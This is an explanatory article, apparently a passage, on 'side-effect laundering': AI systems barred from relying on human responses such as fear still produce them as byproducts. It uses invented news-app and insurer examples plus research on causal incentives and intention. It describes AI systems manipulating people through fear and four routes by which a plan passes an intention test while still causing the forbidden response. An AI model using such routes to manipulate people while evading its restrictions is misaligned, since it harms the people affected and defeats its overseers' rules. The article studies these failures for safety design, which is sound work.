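# Side-effect laundering: when an AI barred only from relying on human responses gets them as byproducts

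## Relying on a person's response and merely foreseeing it

Side-effect laundering is a problem in designing rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposed rules forbid an AI system from using people's reactions as a means to its goal but allow reactions that it merely foresees. A system can obey such a rule and still choose a plan that predictably produces the same reactions as a byproduct. Researchers disagree about whether any test of what a system "intends" can prevent this. The distinction between using a reaction and merely foreseeing it comes from moral philosophy and is much older than AI.

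Two imagined systems illustrate the distinction. Both send messages to the same residents of a riverside town and alarm them equally. The first writes notifications for a news app. Its operator scores it on how often people open the app, and because frightened people do so more often, the system words its messages to frighten them. The second writes river bulletins, and its operator scores it on how closely each forecast matches the level that gauges later record. This week the river will probably flood, and residents are frightened when they read this in the bulletin.

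The notifications and the bulletin alarm each resident equally. But if residents read the notifications calmly, the news app would get fewer opens and its system's score would fall. The bulletin system's score would stay the same even if residents read the bulletin calmly, because the gauges would still record the same level.

A rule-writer might want to stop the news app and leave the bulletins alone. A ban on falsehood would not achieve that, since every notification may be true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes. It is also hard to specify how alarmed the residents should be and score the app against that figure. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from this second difficulty in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.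 They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. They propose removing the system's incentive to push such things in any direction, so that the designer does not have to define the right outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues' proposal also assumes what they call stability, meaning that effects nobody is aiming at are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. In the river town, a system that tries to cause alarm will find the most frightening wording whatever the river is doing, while the alarm a bulletin causes as a side effect rises and falls with the forecast. That is a fair reason to treat the two systems differently. It is much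 less clear that people generally resemble the puzzle box, and Farquhar and colleagues describe proving stability as an open challenge.

### Why foreseen responses get an exemption

A stricter rule would forbid every reaction the system can predict. It would stop the river bulletins and most other useful output. A medical chatbot that explains a diagnosis will predictably worry some patients, and a route planner will predictably send drivers down one road and away from another. Advice that never changed what anyone believed or did would be worthless. Carroll and colleagues argue that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that many such systems are valuable because of that influence. They also reject counting every significant change in a person as harm. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a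 reader informed.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system chooses the order of mathematics exercises to change what pupils know, so it aims at the human response rather than merely foreseeing it. They raise this case against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. It also shows that a rule against relying on any human response would forbid the tutoring system. Rule-writers therefore have to name the responses they want to protect, such as fear or political opinion, and allow systems to rely on others.

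Forbidding effects outright also has a less obvious drawback. If the operator penalised the bulletin system for every change in the residents' mood, the system could raise its score by keeping people calm, for instance by wording a flood forecast so gently that few would act on it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, states more generally that a penalty for moving a variable away from a baseline gives the AI an incentive to control that variable and hold it near the baseline. A rule against relying on the response creates no such incentive. It also leaves room for changes that people may welcome, such as a viewer's new interest in a subject.

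### The basic terms

A human response is what a person comes to believe, feel, want or do because of what the AI does. A means is an effect the plan uses to reach its goal, or end. A side effect, or byproduct, is an effect the plan causes but does not use.

A foreseen effect is one that the system can predict, but that alone does not make it a means. The bulletin system might predict almost exactly how many residents it will frighten, and their fright would still be a side effect.

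An optimizer is a system or training process that picks the option scoring highest on some measure. The definition includes training because much of the selection can happen there. Carroll and colleagues warn that even if a recommender optimizes only for the next click, repeatedly training and adjusting it might favour slow, manipulative strategies that raise the company's profits.

An intention-only restriction bars a system from bringing about a human response as a means or an end but permits the response as a side effect. It does not require the system to avoid influencing people or to keep their opinions or moods constant. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their approach from both requirements.

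Carroll and colleagues use "intention" for a system that people can understand as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they state that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. They distinguish intent from incentive, which exists when a behaviour would raise the system's reward in training. A system may never act on an incentive it has, because it saw too little data or because training settled on a poorer strategy.

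### The doctrine of double effect

The idea that means and side effects deserve different treatment has its classic statement in the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, a harm that would be wrong to cause as a means may sometimes be permissible to cause as a foreseen side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence so long as the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than the defence requires. In 1949 Joseph Mangan listed four conditions that an act with a good and a bad effect must meet together:

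- The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to be in proportion to it.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two wartime bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Both may expect the same number of deaths with the same certainty, yet the doctrine condemns the terror bombing and can permit the tactical bombing. If the civilians escaped unhurt, the terror bomber's plan would fail, but the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well. In the river town, the news app relies on alarm as the terror bomber relies on deaths, while the alarm that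 follows a river bulletin is like the deaths that the tactical bomber foresees.

An intention-only restriction keeps the conditions about intention and means from the doctrine of double effect but drops the one about proportion. Defenders of the doctrine would object to this shortened version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the common misreadings. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, for example, could not excuse the death as merely foreseen. Plausible accounts also require people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that people who foresee harm to others must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. A rule-writer who cites the doctrine to support a test of means alone is therefore citing something stricter than the rule.

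### How to read a causal influence diagram

Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems often use causal influence diagrams to show the difference between a means and a side effect. These graphs show an agent's decisions, its utility (the score it maximises) and the variables between them. By convention, rectangles mark decisions and diamonds mark utility. An arrow from one variable to another means that a change in the first can directly change the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe before it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a reader can follow them forward from a decision to its consequences.

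For the news app, three variables are enough:

message → alarm → app opens

The message is the decision, the alarm is the human response and the number of app opens is the utility. A path leaves the decision, passes through the response and reaches the utility. The river bulletins give a different shape:

message → alarm

message → forecast accuracy

Here the utility is forecast accuracy. An arrow still runs from the bulletin to the alarm, because the bulletin still frightens people, but no arrow runs from the alarm to forecast accuracy. In general, a response can be a means only if a directed path runs from the decision through the response to the utility.

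The path must run from the agent's decision to the variable, and from the variable to the agent's objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier definition under which an agent has an incentive to change any variable it would gain by changing, even one it can't affect. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when no move could cause this. Requiring the path to begin at the agent's decision excludes such cases.

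*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the term "instrumental control incentive" for the case in which an agent can change its utility, U, through a variable, X, that its decision affects. The test is to imagine that the agent follows an optimal policy, one that maximizes expected utility, but that X takes the value X_d it would have had under some other decision, d. Everything else is held fixed. The incentive exists if this change alters expected utility whichever optimal policy the agent follows. In symbols, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

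To illustrate the test, suppose that 30 of every 100 people who receive the news app's frightening notification open the app. Now keep the notification the same but set the recipients' alarm to the level a calm message would have produced, and suppose only 18 open it. The difference of 12 is the benefit the app gets through alarm. (The other 18 open the app out of interest, which a fuller diagram would show as an arrow straight from the message to app opens.) The same change to alarm doesn't affect the bulletin system's score. In an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the test differently. They imagine two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it by every other route. If the copy confined to X makes any difference to utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive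 on X.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues originally used the term "control incentive". In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) examined a recommender redesigned to have no such incentive over its users' opinions and argued that the redesign could still fail. After this criticism, researchers behind the concept agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing its true objective, and they changed the name to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish instrumental influence from side effects. Carey later added a broader term, "impact incentive", for influence of either kind. An impact incentive is possible whenever the response and the utility both lie downstream of the decision, even on separate branches, so the term covers the alarm caused by the river bulletins.

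The response cannot be a means if the path is missing from the diagram. When the path is present, the response may be a means, but the diagram alone is not enough to tell whether it is or how strong the incentive would be. Carey points out both limits, and the more basic one that somebody has to know the causal structure well enough to draw the arrows.

### Laundering without a wish to cheat

An intention-only restriction applies to the causal path from the decision through the response to the utility, but not to the link from the decision to the response on its own. Side-effect laundering means satisfying such a restriction with a plan that still produces the restricted response, which now counts as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own method, a policy with no incentive to control the delicate part of the world may still affect it systematically while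 pursuing another objective.

The word "laundering" describes this result and does not imply any intent to cheat. Once the operator forbids reliance on alarm, the news app's system picks the highest-scoring plan still allowed. If that plan happens to fill the screen with flood stories, the residents end up as frightened as they were before the ban.

There are four main views on whether a test of intention can prevent side-effect laundering. The most optimistic is that a sufficiently precise causal definition of intention is enough. Some people would change the training objective so that the AI gains nothing from the person's response, and the response's benefits can't help to select a plan. Sceptics reply that a means can always be redescribed as a side effect, which philosophers call the closeness problem. Others conclude that foreseen or actual effects must count whatever the system intended,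 much as some legal rules treat people as having intended results they foresaw as virtually certain.

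## How a plan can produce the forbidden response as a byproduct

An insurer in the river town uses an AI system to sell flood cover. The insurer scores the system on sales and forbids it to rely on customers' fear. The system can choose among four plans: a plain offer, letters that try to scare people, an accurate but alarming bulletin about flood risk that includes an offer of cover, and the same bulletin with a discount. The invented figures below give expected sales per hundred customers.

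| Plan | Sales with fear at its usual level | Extra sales from added fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Scare letters | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Alarming bulletin | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Bulletin with discount | 10.1 | 8 | 18.1 |

The usual level of fear is what customers would feel under a default action, here the plain offer. We can split each total by imagining that the message is sent but fear stays at that level, as in the test on the news app. The sales that would still happen are "calm sales", and the rest are "fear sales".

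Without a restriction, the system sends the scare letters, because their total of 20 is the highest. That plan relies on fear for four of every five sales.

To enforce its ban, the insurer needs a check that software can run. Rule 1 requires a plan to achieve something without added fear and sets the minimum at 5 calm sales. The letters produce only 4, so they fail. Of the three plans that pass, the alarming bulletin has the highest total, so the system sends it. The insurer loses one sale per hundred customers, and fear sales drop only from 16 to 14. The bulletin also has a respectable purpose, since it tells people about a real risk and some would buy cover on that information alone.

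Under the stricter Rule 2, a plan passes only if it would still beat every alternative with fear at its usual level. Only the discounted bulletin passes, with 10.1 calm sales against 10 for the plain offer. The system sends it, and fear brings in 8 more sales. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a similar idea. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of an action if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

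Rule 3 leaves all four plans available but gives the system no credit for fear sales. It greatly simplifies the path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose, which scores an action as if the protected part of the world had followed its default course. The system again sends the discounted bulletin, which now scores 10.1.

Rules 2 and 3 therefore lead to the same plan and the same fear. They also lead to the same plan if the discount works slightly less well, so that the discounted bulletin has only 9.9 calm sales. The plain offer is then the only plan that passes rule 2 and the highest scorer under rule 3, and neither rule adds any fear.

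But an insurer might hesitate to reject a plan over a tenth of a sale, since nobody can estimate calm sales that precisely. Suppose it adds a tolerance to rule 2, so that a plan passes if its calm sales come within 0.2 of the best. The plain offer passes with 10 and the discounted bulletin with 9.9. The system then compares their totals, 10 and 17.9, and sends the bulletin. It has given up 0.1 calm sales to gain 8 fear sales. Errors in the estimates can also lead to the wrong choice under rule 3, but the fear sales don't affect the choice under that rule.

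### Sought and coincident byproducts

The results differ because rules 1 and 2 filter the plans, while rule 3 changes the score. Under a filter, the system discards some plans and then picks the remaining plan with the largest b + f, where b is the plan's calm sales and f is its fear sales. A fear sale still counts as much as any other, so the system will give up calm sales for a larger number of fear sales whenever the filter allows it.

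Rule 1 leaves the system plenty of room to trade calm sales for fear sales. By choosing the alarming bulletin over the discounted one, it loses 5.1 calm sales and gains 6 fear sales. A tolerance of t on rule 2 lets the system give up as many as t calm sales, with no limit on the fear sales it gains in return. With no tolerance, it can't give up any calm sales, but fear sales could still decide between tied plans if the rule allowed both.

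Under rule 3 the system picks the largest b. Doubling every plan's fear sales, or cutting them to zero, would not change its choice.

A sought byproduct is a response that counts as a side effect even though its benefits helped get the plan selected. The philosopher Frances Kamm gives the example of a host who throws a party only because the guests will feel indebted and help clean up. A coincident byproduct is a response that comes with the best permitted plan but whose benefits played no part in selecting it.

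We can tell the two apart in the insurance example by setting all the fear sales to zero and running the selection again. With the original figures, rule 1 now picks the discounted bulletin instead of the alarming one. The alarming bulletin won because of its fear sales, so the fear it caused was a sought byproduct. Rule 3 and rule 2 without a tolerance each pick the same plan as before, so the fear was coincident in both cases.

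An optimizer that is truly indifferent to a response can produce only coincident byproducts, because the score it uses to choose a plan leaves out any benefit from the response. This guarantee covers only why the response occurs, so the response may still be strong and frequent. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the content a user finds most interesting, given what the user already believes, might also be the content that would radicalise them. A recommender that scored content purely on interest would still show it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, likewise accept that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers and filter bubbles.

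Indifference is also different from avoidance. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, works through a game that shows this, formalising an idea from the AI researcher Chris Olah. An AI must ignore any effect its actions have by way of a shutdown button. It can do one of four things:

- shut down at once
- press the button itself and then shut down
- make 10 paperclips, which leads to a press of the button
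- destroy the button and make 9 paperclips

If nobody presses the button, the AI scores a point for each paperclip. If somebody does, paperclips are worth nothing, and shutting down at once is worth 10 points. The AI ignores its effect on the button by treating the chance of a press as independent of its actions. When that chance is below one half, it does best to make 10 paperclips, but this makes a press certain. When the chance is above one half, it does best to shut down at once, but then no press occurs. The only stable policy is to do each half the time. The AI never destroys the button, because it gains nothing from protecting itself. It also makes no effort to avoid a press, and half the time its actions cause one.

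*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns a point whenever the user watches. It can show the comedy or drama that the user prefers, or it can show something addictive. The user will watch either way, so the helpful policy and the addictive one tie exactly. Which one the system adopts then depends on chance or a quirk of its training, and even a slight extra reward for longer viewing could break the tie.

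### Four routes past the test

If some part of the selection process still rewards fear, there are at least four ways a plan can pass a test of intention and yet produce fear. A search through enough plans will find such plans because they score well.

One way is to add an independent justification, such as the discount. The alarming bulletin has 5 calm sales and fails rule 2, but the discount adds another 5.1, which is enough for it to pass. This depends on the other plans in the comparison. If the insurer could attach the same discount to the plain offer and again gain 5.1 sales, that plan would have 15.1 calm sales, and the discounted bulletin would fail rule 2 and lose under rule 3. So the discount justifies the bulletin only if nobody has thought of offering it without the bulletin, or if the insurer has some reason to offer the two together.

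Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies their definition choose the alternatives, and that choice can change which results count as intended. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. If the insurer compared each plan only with sending nothing, even the scare letters would pass rule 2, because they produce 4 calm sales and sending nothing produces none.

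A plan can also include a backup that makes the response unnecessary. Suppose the system sends the scare letters and, a week later, the plain offer to everyone who has not bought cover. If customers read the letters calmly, 4 would buy at once, and the follow-up might raise the total to 10. That is within 0.2 of the discounted bulletin's 10.1, so the plan would pass rule 2 with the tolerance. It would then win, because with real, frightened customers it sells at least 20. Fear drives most of those sales, but the insurer can truthfully say that the plan would sell reasonably well without it.

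The same difficulty arises in defining causes. In a standard example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered anyway, but Suzy's throw still caused it to shatter. Their remedy is to imagine that Suzy did not throw, while still assuming that Billy did not throw either. The insurer could do the same for the customers who bought straight from the letters. None of them received a follow-up, so the insurer should imagine them calm and still without a follow-up. In that case, most of them would not have bought.

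A similar problem arises when a plan has two effects and either would be reason enough to carry it out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella. He gains from each death and would plant the bomb for either one alone, so a test that considers the deaths one at a time finds that he intended neither. For the same reason, an AI that both frightened and shamed its customers might satisfy separate rules against relying on fear and relying on shame.

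Their full definition closes this gap. The analyst supposes that an alternative also had some of the plan's effects, and looks for the smallest set of effects that would make the alternative at least as good as the plan. Every effect in that set counts as intended, so Louis intended both deaths. When the plain offer is the only alternative, the discounted bulletin passes rule 2, but this definition counts its fear as intended. The plain offer would reach 18 with the bulletin's fear sales added, or 10.1 with the bulletin's calm sales in place of its own. It needs both changes to match the bulletin's 18.1, so the fear is in the smallest set.

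The third route relies on a close proxy for the response. Frightened customers tend to look up their address on an online flood map before they buy. Suppose the insurer adopts rule 3, but its model attributes the sales caused by fear to map searches. The model counts those sales as permitted, and the system goes back to sending scare letters. A correct causal model would lower the number of searches along with the fear, because the fear causes them. But if fear and searches always rise together, sales records alone may not show which one produces the sales. Armstrong and Gorman's criticism of redesigned recommenders centers on a case of this kind, set in a mobile game.

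A wrong estimate for a single plan can be enough to cause trouble. If the insurer's model is right about three plans but wrongly predicts 11 calm sales from the scare letters, rule 3 picks the letters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a railway example with the same structure. An agent sets two switches, giving four possible outcomes. Its values match people's values on three of them, but it rates the fourth, a crash, above all the others. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, a check that tolerates disagreement about even one outcome can let through values this bad. The theorem does not show how likely training is to produce such values.

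The last route is selection by a process outside the tested agent. Suppose the insurer trains twenty copies of its system under rule 3, and each is indifferent to fear. By chance, some write in a more alarming tone than others. Every month the sales department keeps the copies with the highest total sales and replaces the rest with duplicates of them. After a year, most of the copies will probably write in an alarming tone. An inspector who tested any copy would find no reliance on fear, because the selection for fear happened in the sales department, possibly without anyone there thinking about fear.

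*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments in which adding an outer selection loop of this kind could completely change how a learner behaved, even though the performance measure stayed the same. The insurer could fix this by also leaving fear sales out of the figures that the sales department uses. The whole process, and not just each copy, would then be indifferent to fear.

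### The nearest unblocked strategy

The move from the scare letters to the alarming bulletin is an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that when designers add a penalty to exclude a system's best plan, X, the system may settle on X′, the most similar plan that does not trigger the penalty.

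In the main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise that, it plans to use cocaine instead. Later they penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people. Its next plan is to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and eventually to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes more capable and can consider more plans.

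Arbital gives three conditions under which designers should expect this. First, the system chooses plans for their consequences, or runs some other search that could find a similar plan with the same advantage. Second, the range of possible plans is too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbours of X. Third, the designers have not completely specified what they value. An insurer with only four plans can inspect them all, so the second condition doesn't hold. It holds once the system writes its own messages, because nobody can list every wording that might frighten a customer.

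A penalty on heroin leads the AI in the example to a different drug or a different way of delivering it. Under a restriction that covers only intention, the AI's search can find a substitute similar to fear, but it can also find a plan that causes fear itself and passes the test.

The first condition explains why rule 3 is more than another patch. A search moves from X to X′ because X′ has the same advantage that made X attractive. For the scare letters, that advantage was fear sales. Once the score excludes fear sales, the letters are worth only 4, and a plan gains nothing by resembling them. The nearest unblocked strategy therefore accounts for sought byproducts but not coincident ones.

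Arbital's remedy is to have a system choose from a conservative list of approved strategies, instead of from everything not on a list of forbidden ones. The insurer could approve message templates in advance. Its staff would then have to judge how much alarm a template may cause, which a rule about intention was supposed to spare them.

One commenter on the Arbital page agrees that a system which maximises a simple goal minus a few ad hoc penalties is bound to fail, and so doubts that anyone will build one. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up choosing the best option from a rich range even if their designers set out to build something else. The commenter's doubt should do little to reassure the insurer, because a sales target with a ban attached is very close to the design that both sides consider hopeless.

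### Variables left out of the objective

A system that gains nothing from fear may still cause a great deal of it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes one reason why. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

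Under rule 3, fear is one of the variables left out. The system has no reason to increase or limit it, so the amount of fear depends on how the system pursues calm sales.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain how this can lead to an extreme. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the system's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so it would not yet have reached its best state.

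One example of the model is a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their objective includes only the first two. The total value to the designers rises at first because the system improves revenue and engagement. It then falls as the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers include in the objective.

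In the insurance example, calm could be the missing attribute. Suppose the bulletin must fit on one page. A paragraph explaining that most houses will stay dry would reassure people, but it would leave less room to describe the discount. If describing the discount brings in more calm sales, the system will cut the reassurance. Customers then become as frightened as a bulletin of that kind can make them, even though the system gains nothing from their fear. With unlimited space, the system would have no reason to cut the paragraph. If the paragraph itself helped to sell cover, the system would expand it and fear would fall. Under rule 3, then, whether fear rises or falls depends on what competes with calm for the same space, money or attention.

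*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online essay, disputes Russell's claim, arguing that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty might well discourage the insurer's system from sending unusual messages, since it could not be sure how they would sell. But under rule 3 it would be cautious only about losing calm sales, so it would have no reason to avoid a familiar style of bulletin that sold reliably, even if it frightened everyone.

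Cross and colleagues report that Neth (2026) has a different criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which is that it covers only objectives that omit some attributes altogether. They report that Neth suggests studying simplified objectives that still respond to every attribute. Cross and colleagues analyse such objectives and find a condition under which some of them are catastrophic too. So the insurer might still get a bad result if it included calm in the score but represented it too crudely.

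Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard a system optimises. They mention one such design, the quantilizer, which chooses from a top-scoring share of the options instead of always taking the best. Under rule 3, a quantilizer that picked at random from the better half of the insurer's four plans would send the plain offer half the time and the discounted bulletin the rest of the time. If it ranked the plans by total sales, the better half would be the scare letters and the alarming bulletin.

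## First view: a precise causal definition of intention is enough

Rules 1 and 2 let frightening plans through because both depend on how well a plan would sell to calm customers, which a discount or a follow-up letter can improve. People who hold the first view blame the rules for this and think a better definition of intention would fix it. Under the definition they favour, the analyst leaves the plan unchanged, supposes that an alternative would affect people in the same way, and compares the two again. If the plain offer would sell just as well to equally frightened customers, then fear was the system's reason for choosing the frightening plan over it, even if the insurer calls the fear a side effect.

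Criminal courts already treat the means a person chooses as intended, whatever the person calls it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt a public official, regardless of what he hoped to achieve.

Ashton draws on cases like this to list twelve requirements for a legal definition of intent that could apply to software. An agent that intends an end must also intend the steps needed to reach it. It must foresee that its action can cause the result, but it need not think the result likely. Otherwise an assassin who killed the target with a shot that was unlikely to hit could deny intending the death. Intent is judged by what the agent believed when it acted, not by whether it succeeded. The definition must also allow near-certain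 side effects to count as intended in a weaker, "oblique" sense. The definitions in this section meet most of these requirements, but not the one about side effects.

### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. The first step, described in the previous section, finds the smallest set of effects that would make an alternative as good as the plan. This identifies the variables the agent intends to affect. In the second step, the agent intends whichever value of those variables has the highest expected utility among the values it thinks possible. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the operation may kill the patient, intends to affect whether the patient lives. The surgeon intends only the cure, even if the patient dies.

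Ward and colleagues replace the two steps with one. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without a fire, he would no longer want to start one, so he intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would want the fire just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

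This definition covers means as well as ends, and nobody has to decide beforehand which steps count as means. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it can fetch coffee. If somebody guaranteed one of these steps, the robot could skip it, so by this definition it intends all of them.

### Several reasons, minimal sets and particular settings

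The simple definition can miss an intention when an agent has several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look generous to her friends and get a tax deduction. No one of these reasons alone would be enough for her to give. Her gift also puts her on the charity's mailing list.

Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to Alice and the gift costs her 6. Giving is then worth 12 − 6 = 6 overall. If she kept her money and one benefit came anyway, she would have only 4, so she would still prefer to give. Under a test that guarantees one outcome at a time, she would therefore count as intending none of them. If the analyst guarantees any two benefits together, keeping the money is worth 8 and she has no reason to give.

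Because the analyst can guarantee several outcomes together, the definition must exclude irrelevant ones. For example, guaranteeing two benefits plus the newsletter would also make keeping the money worth 8. Ward and colleagues therefore require the set of guaranteed outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would be enough. The newsletter never belongs to a minimal set, because any set that works with it also works without it. Each of the three benefits belongs to a minimal pair, so Alice intends all three.

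The last refinement deals with chance. Take the recommender from the previous section, which can show either what the user prefers or something addictive. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which also gives the system a high reward. The system can't cause this and would get the reward whatever it showed. Ward and colleagues therefore have the analyst guarantee an outcome only in particular settings, where a setting is one way chance might turn out. The list of settings must also be minimal. Under this version, the system intends the user to watch when its choice of content matters, but not when the user is asleep.

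Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gets this case backwards. If the best outcome for the system is that the user is asleep, the definition's second step counts that outcome as intended, even though the system has no influence over it.

With all three refinements, an agent following a policy π intends an outcome in a given setting if these conditions hold:

- The outcome belongs to a set of variables, Y, and the setting is one of those, W, in which the analyst guarantees it.
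- For some alternative policy π̂, E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U(Y_π|W)].
- No smaller set of variables or settings satisfies the same inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from the policy it chose. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if, in the listed settings, every variable in Y took the value it would have had under the chosen policy. When the right side is at least as large, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer the policy it chose.

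In the recommender example, the system counts as intending the user to watch under both the addictive policy and the helpful one. To forbid only the addictive policy, a rule-writer needs a separate variable for craving, between the content and the watching. Suppose the alternative is to show everyone comedy. Addictive content does better only because craving now makes people who prefer drama watch. If those people were certain to have the same craving even when shown comedy, the comedy policy would do just as well, so the system intends the craving in those users.

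### Why an intended outcome must lie on a path to utility

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome has the same value under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing and a minimal set can't contain it. If no path leads from the outcome to the utility, guaranteeing the outcome can't make any policy more attractive, so a minimal set can't contain it either.

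The theorem is therefore consistent with the diagrams in the first section, where the river bulletin system can't intend the alarm but the news app's system might. For the converse, Ward and colleagues prove only that, for any diagram with such a path, the agent would intend the outcome under some probabilities and utilities.

The same paths also determine whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. An incentive depends on what optimal policies could gain, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision must be an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intend something it believes will happen whatever it does.

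### The definition applied to the insurance plans

The definition can be applied to the insurer's system with the plain offer as the only alternative, assuming that a given amount of fear adds the same number of sales to any message. The plain offer makes 10 sales per hundred customers. The table shows how many it would make if the analyst guaranteed it the fear another plan causes, that plan's calm sales, or both.

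| Plan sent | Its total sales | Plain offer with the plan's fear | Plain offer with the plan's calm sales | Plain offer with both | What the system intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scare letters | 20 | 26 | 4 | 20 | Fear |
| Alarming bulletin | 19 | 24 | 5 | 19 | Fear |
| Bulletin with discount | 18.1 | 18 | 10.1 | 18.1 | Fear and calm sales |

If the same level of fear alone were guaranteed, the plain offer would sell 24, so the system would have no reason to send the alarming bulletin. The discounted bulletin is closer to Alice's gift. The plain offer matches it only if both effects are guaranteed, so the system intends the fear as one of two joint reasons for sending it.

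A larger discount would not help. Suppose a plan makes b calm sales and f fear sales, and outsells the plain offer. If b is 10 or less, the plain offer with the fear guaranteed sells 10 + f, which is at least b + f, so guaranteeing the fear alone is enough. If b is more than 10, the plain offer sells too few with only the fear guaranteed, and f too few with only the calm sales guaranteed, so the analyst has to guarantee both. So fear counts as intended whenever it brings in any extra sales, however good the plan's other justification.

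The system still intends the fear if it follows the scare letters with the plain offer as a backup. This plan makes 10 sales to calm customers, but so does the plain offer by itself, so everything the letters add comes from fear. If the analyst guaranteed that fear, the plain offer alone would do just as well as the full plan.

If the insurer banned every plan in which the fear counts as intended, only the plain offer would be left. This is the strongest evidence for the first view, because the same ban under rules 1 and 2 let at least one bulletin through. But the definition is very strict. A frank bulletin with 50 calm sales and one fear sale would fail, because the definition gives only a yes or a no and doesn't measure how much the fear mattered. It also catches coincident byproducts. Under rule 2 without a tolerance, fear made no difference to the choice, but the system's score still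 includes the 8 fear sales, so the system counts as intending the fear.

Under the refinement about settings, a system can frighten every customer while intending to frighten only a few. Suppose the discounted bulletin frightens all 100 customers and this persuades 8 of them to buy. If each customer is a separate setting, the minimal list contains only those 8, because guaranteeing fear in the others would add no sales. The system then intends to frighten 8 people and frightens the other 92 as a side effect. A ban on plans with any intended fear would still prohibit the bulletin, but an inspector who used the definition to count the people wronged would leave out those 92.

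### The choice of alternatives

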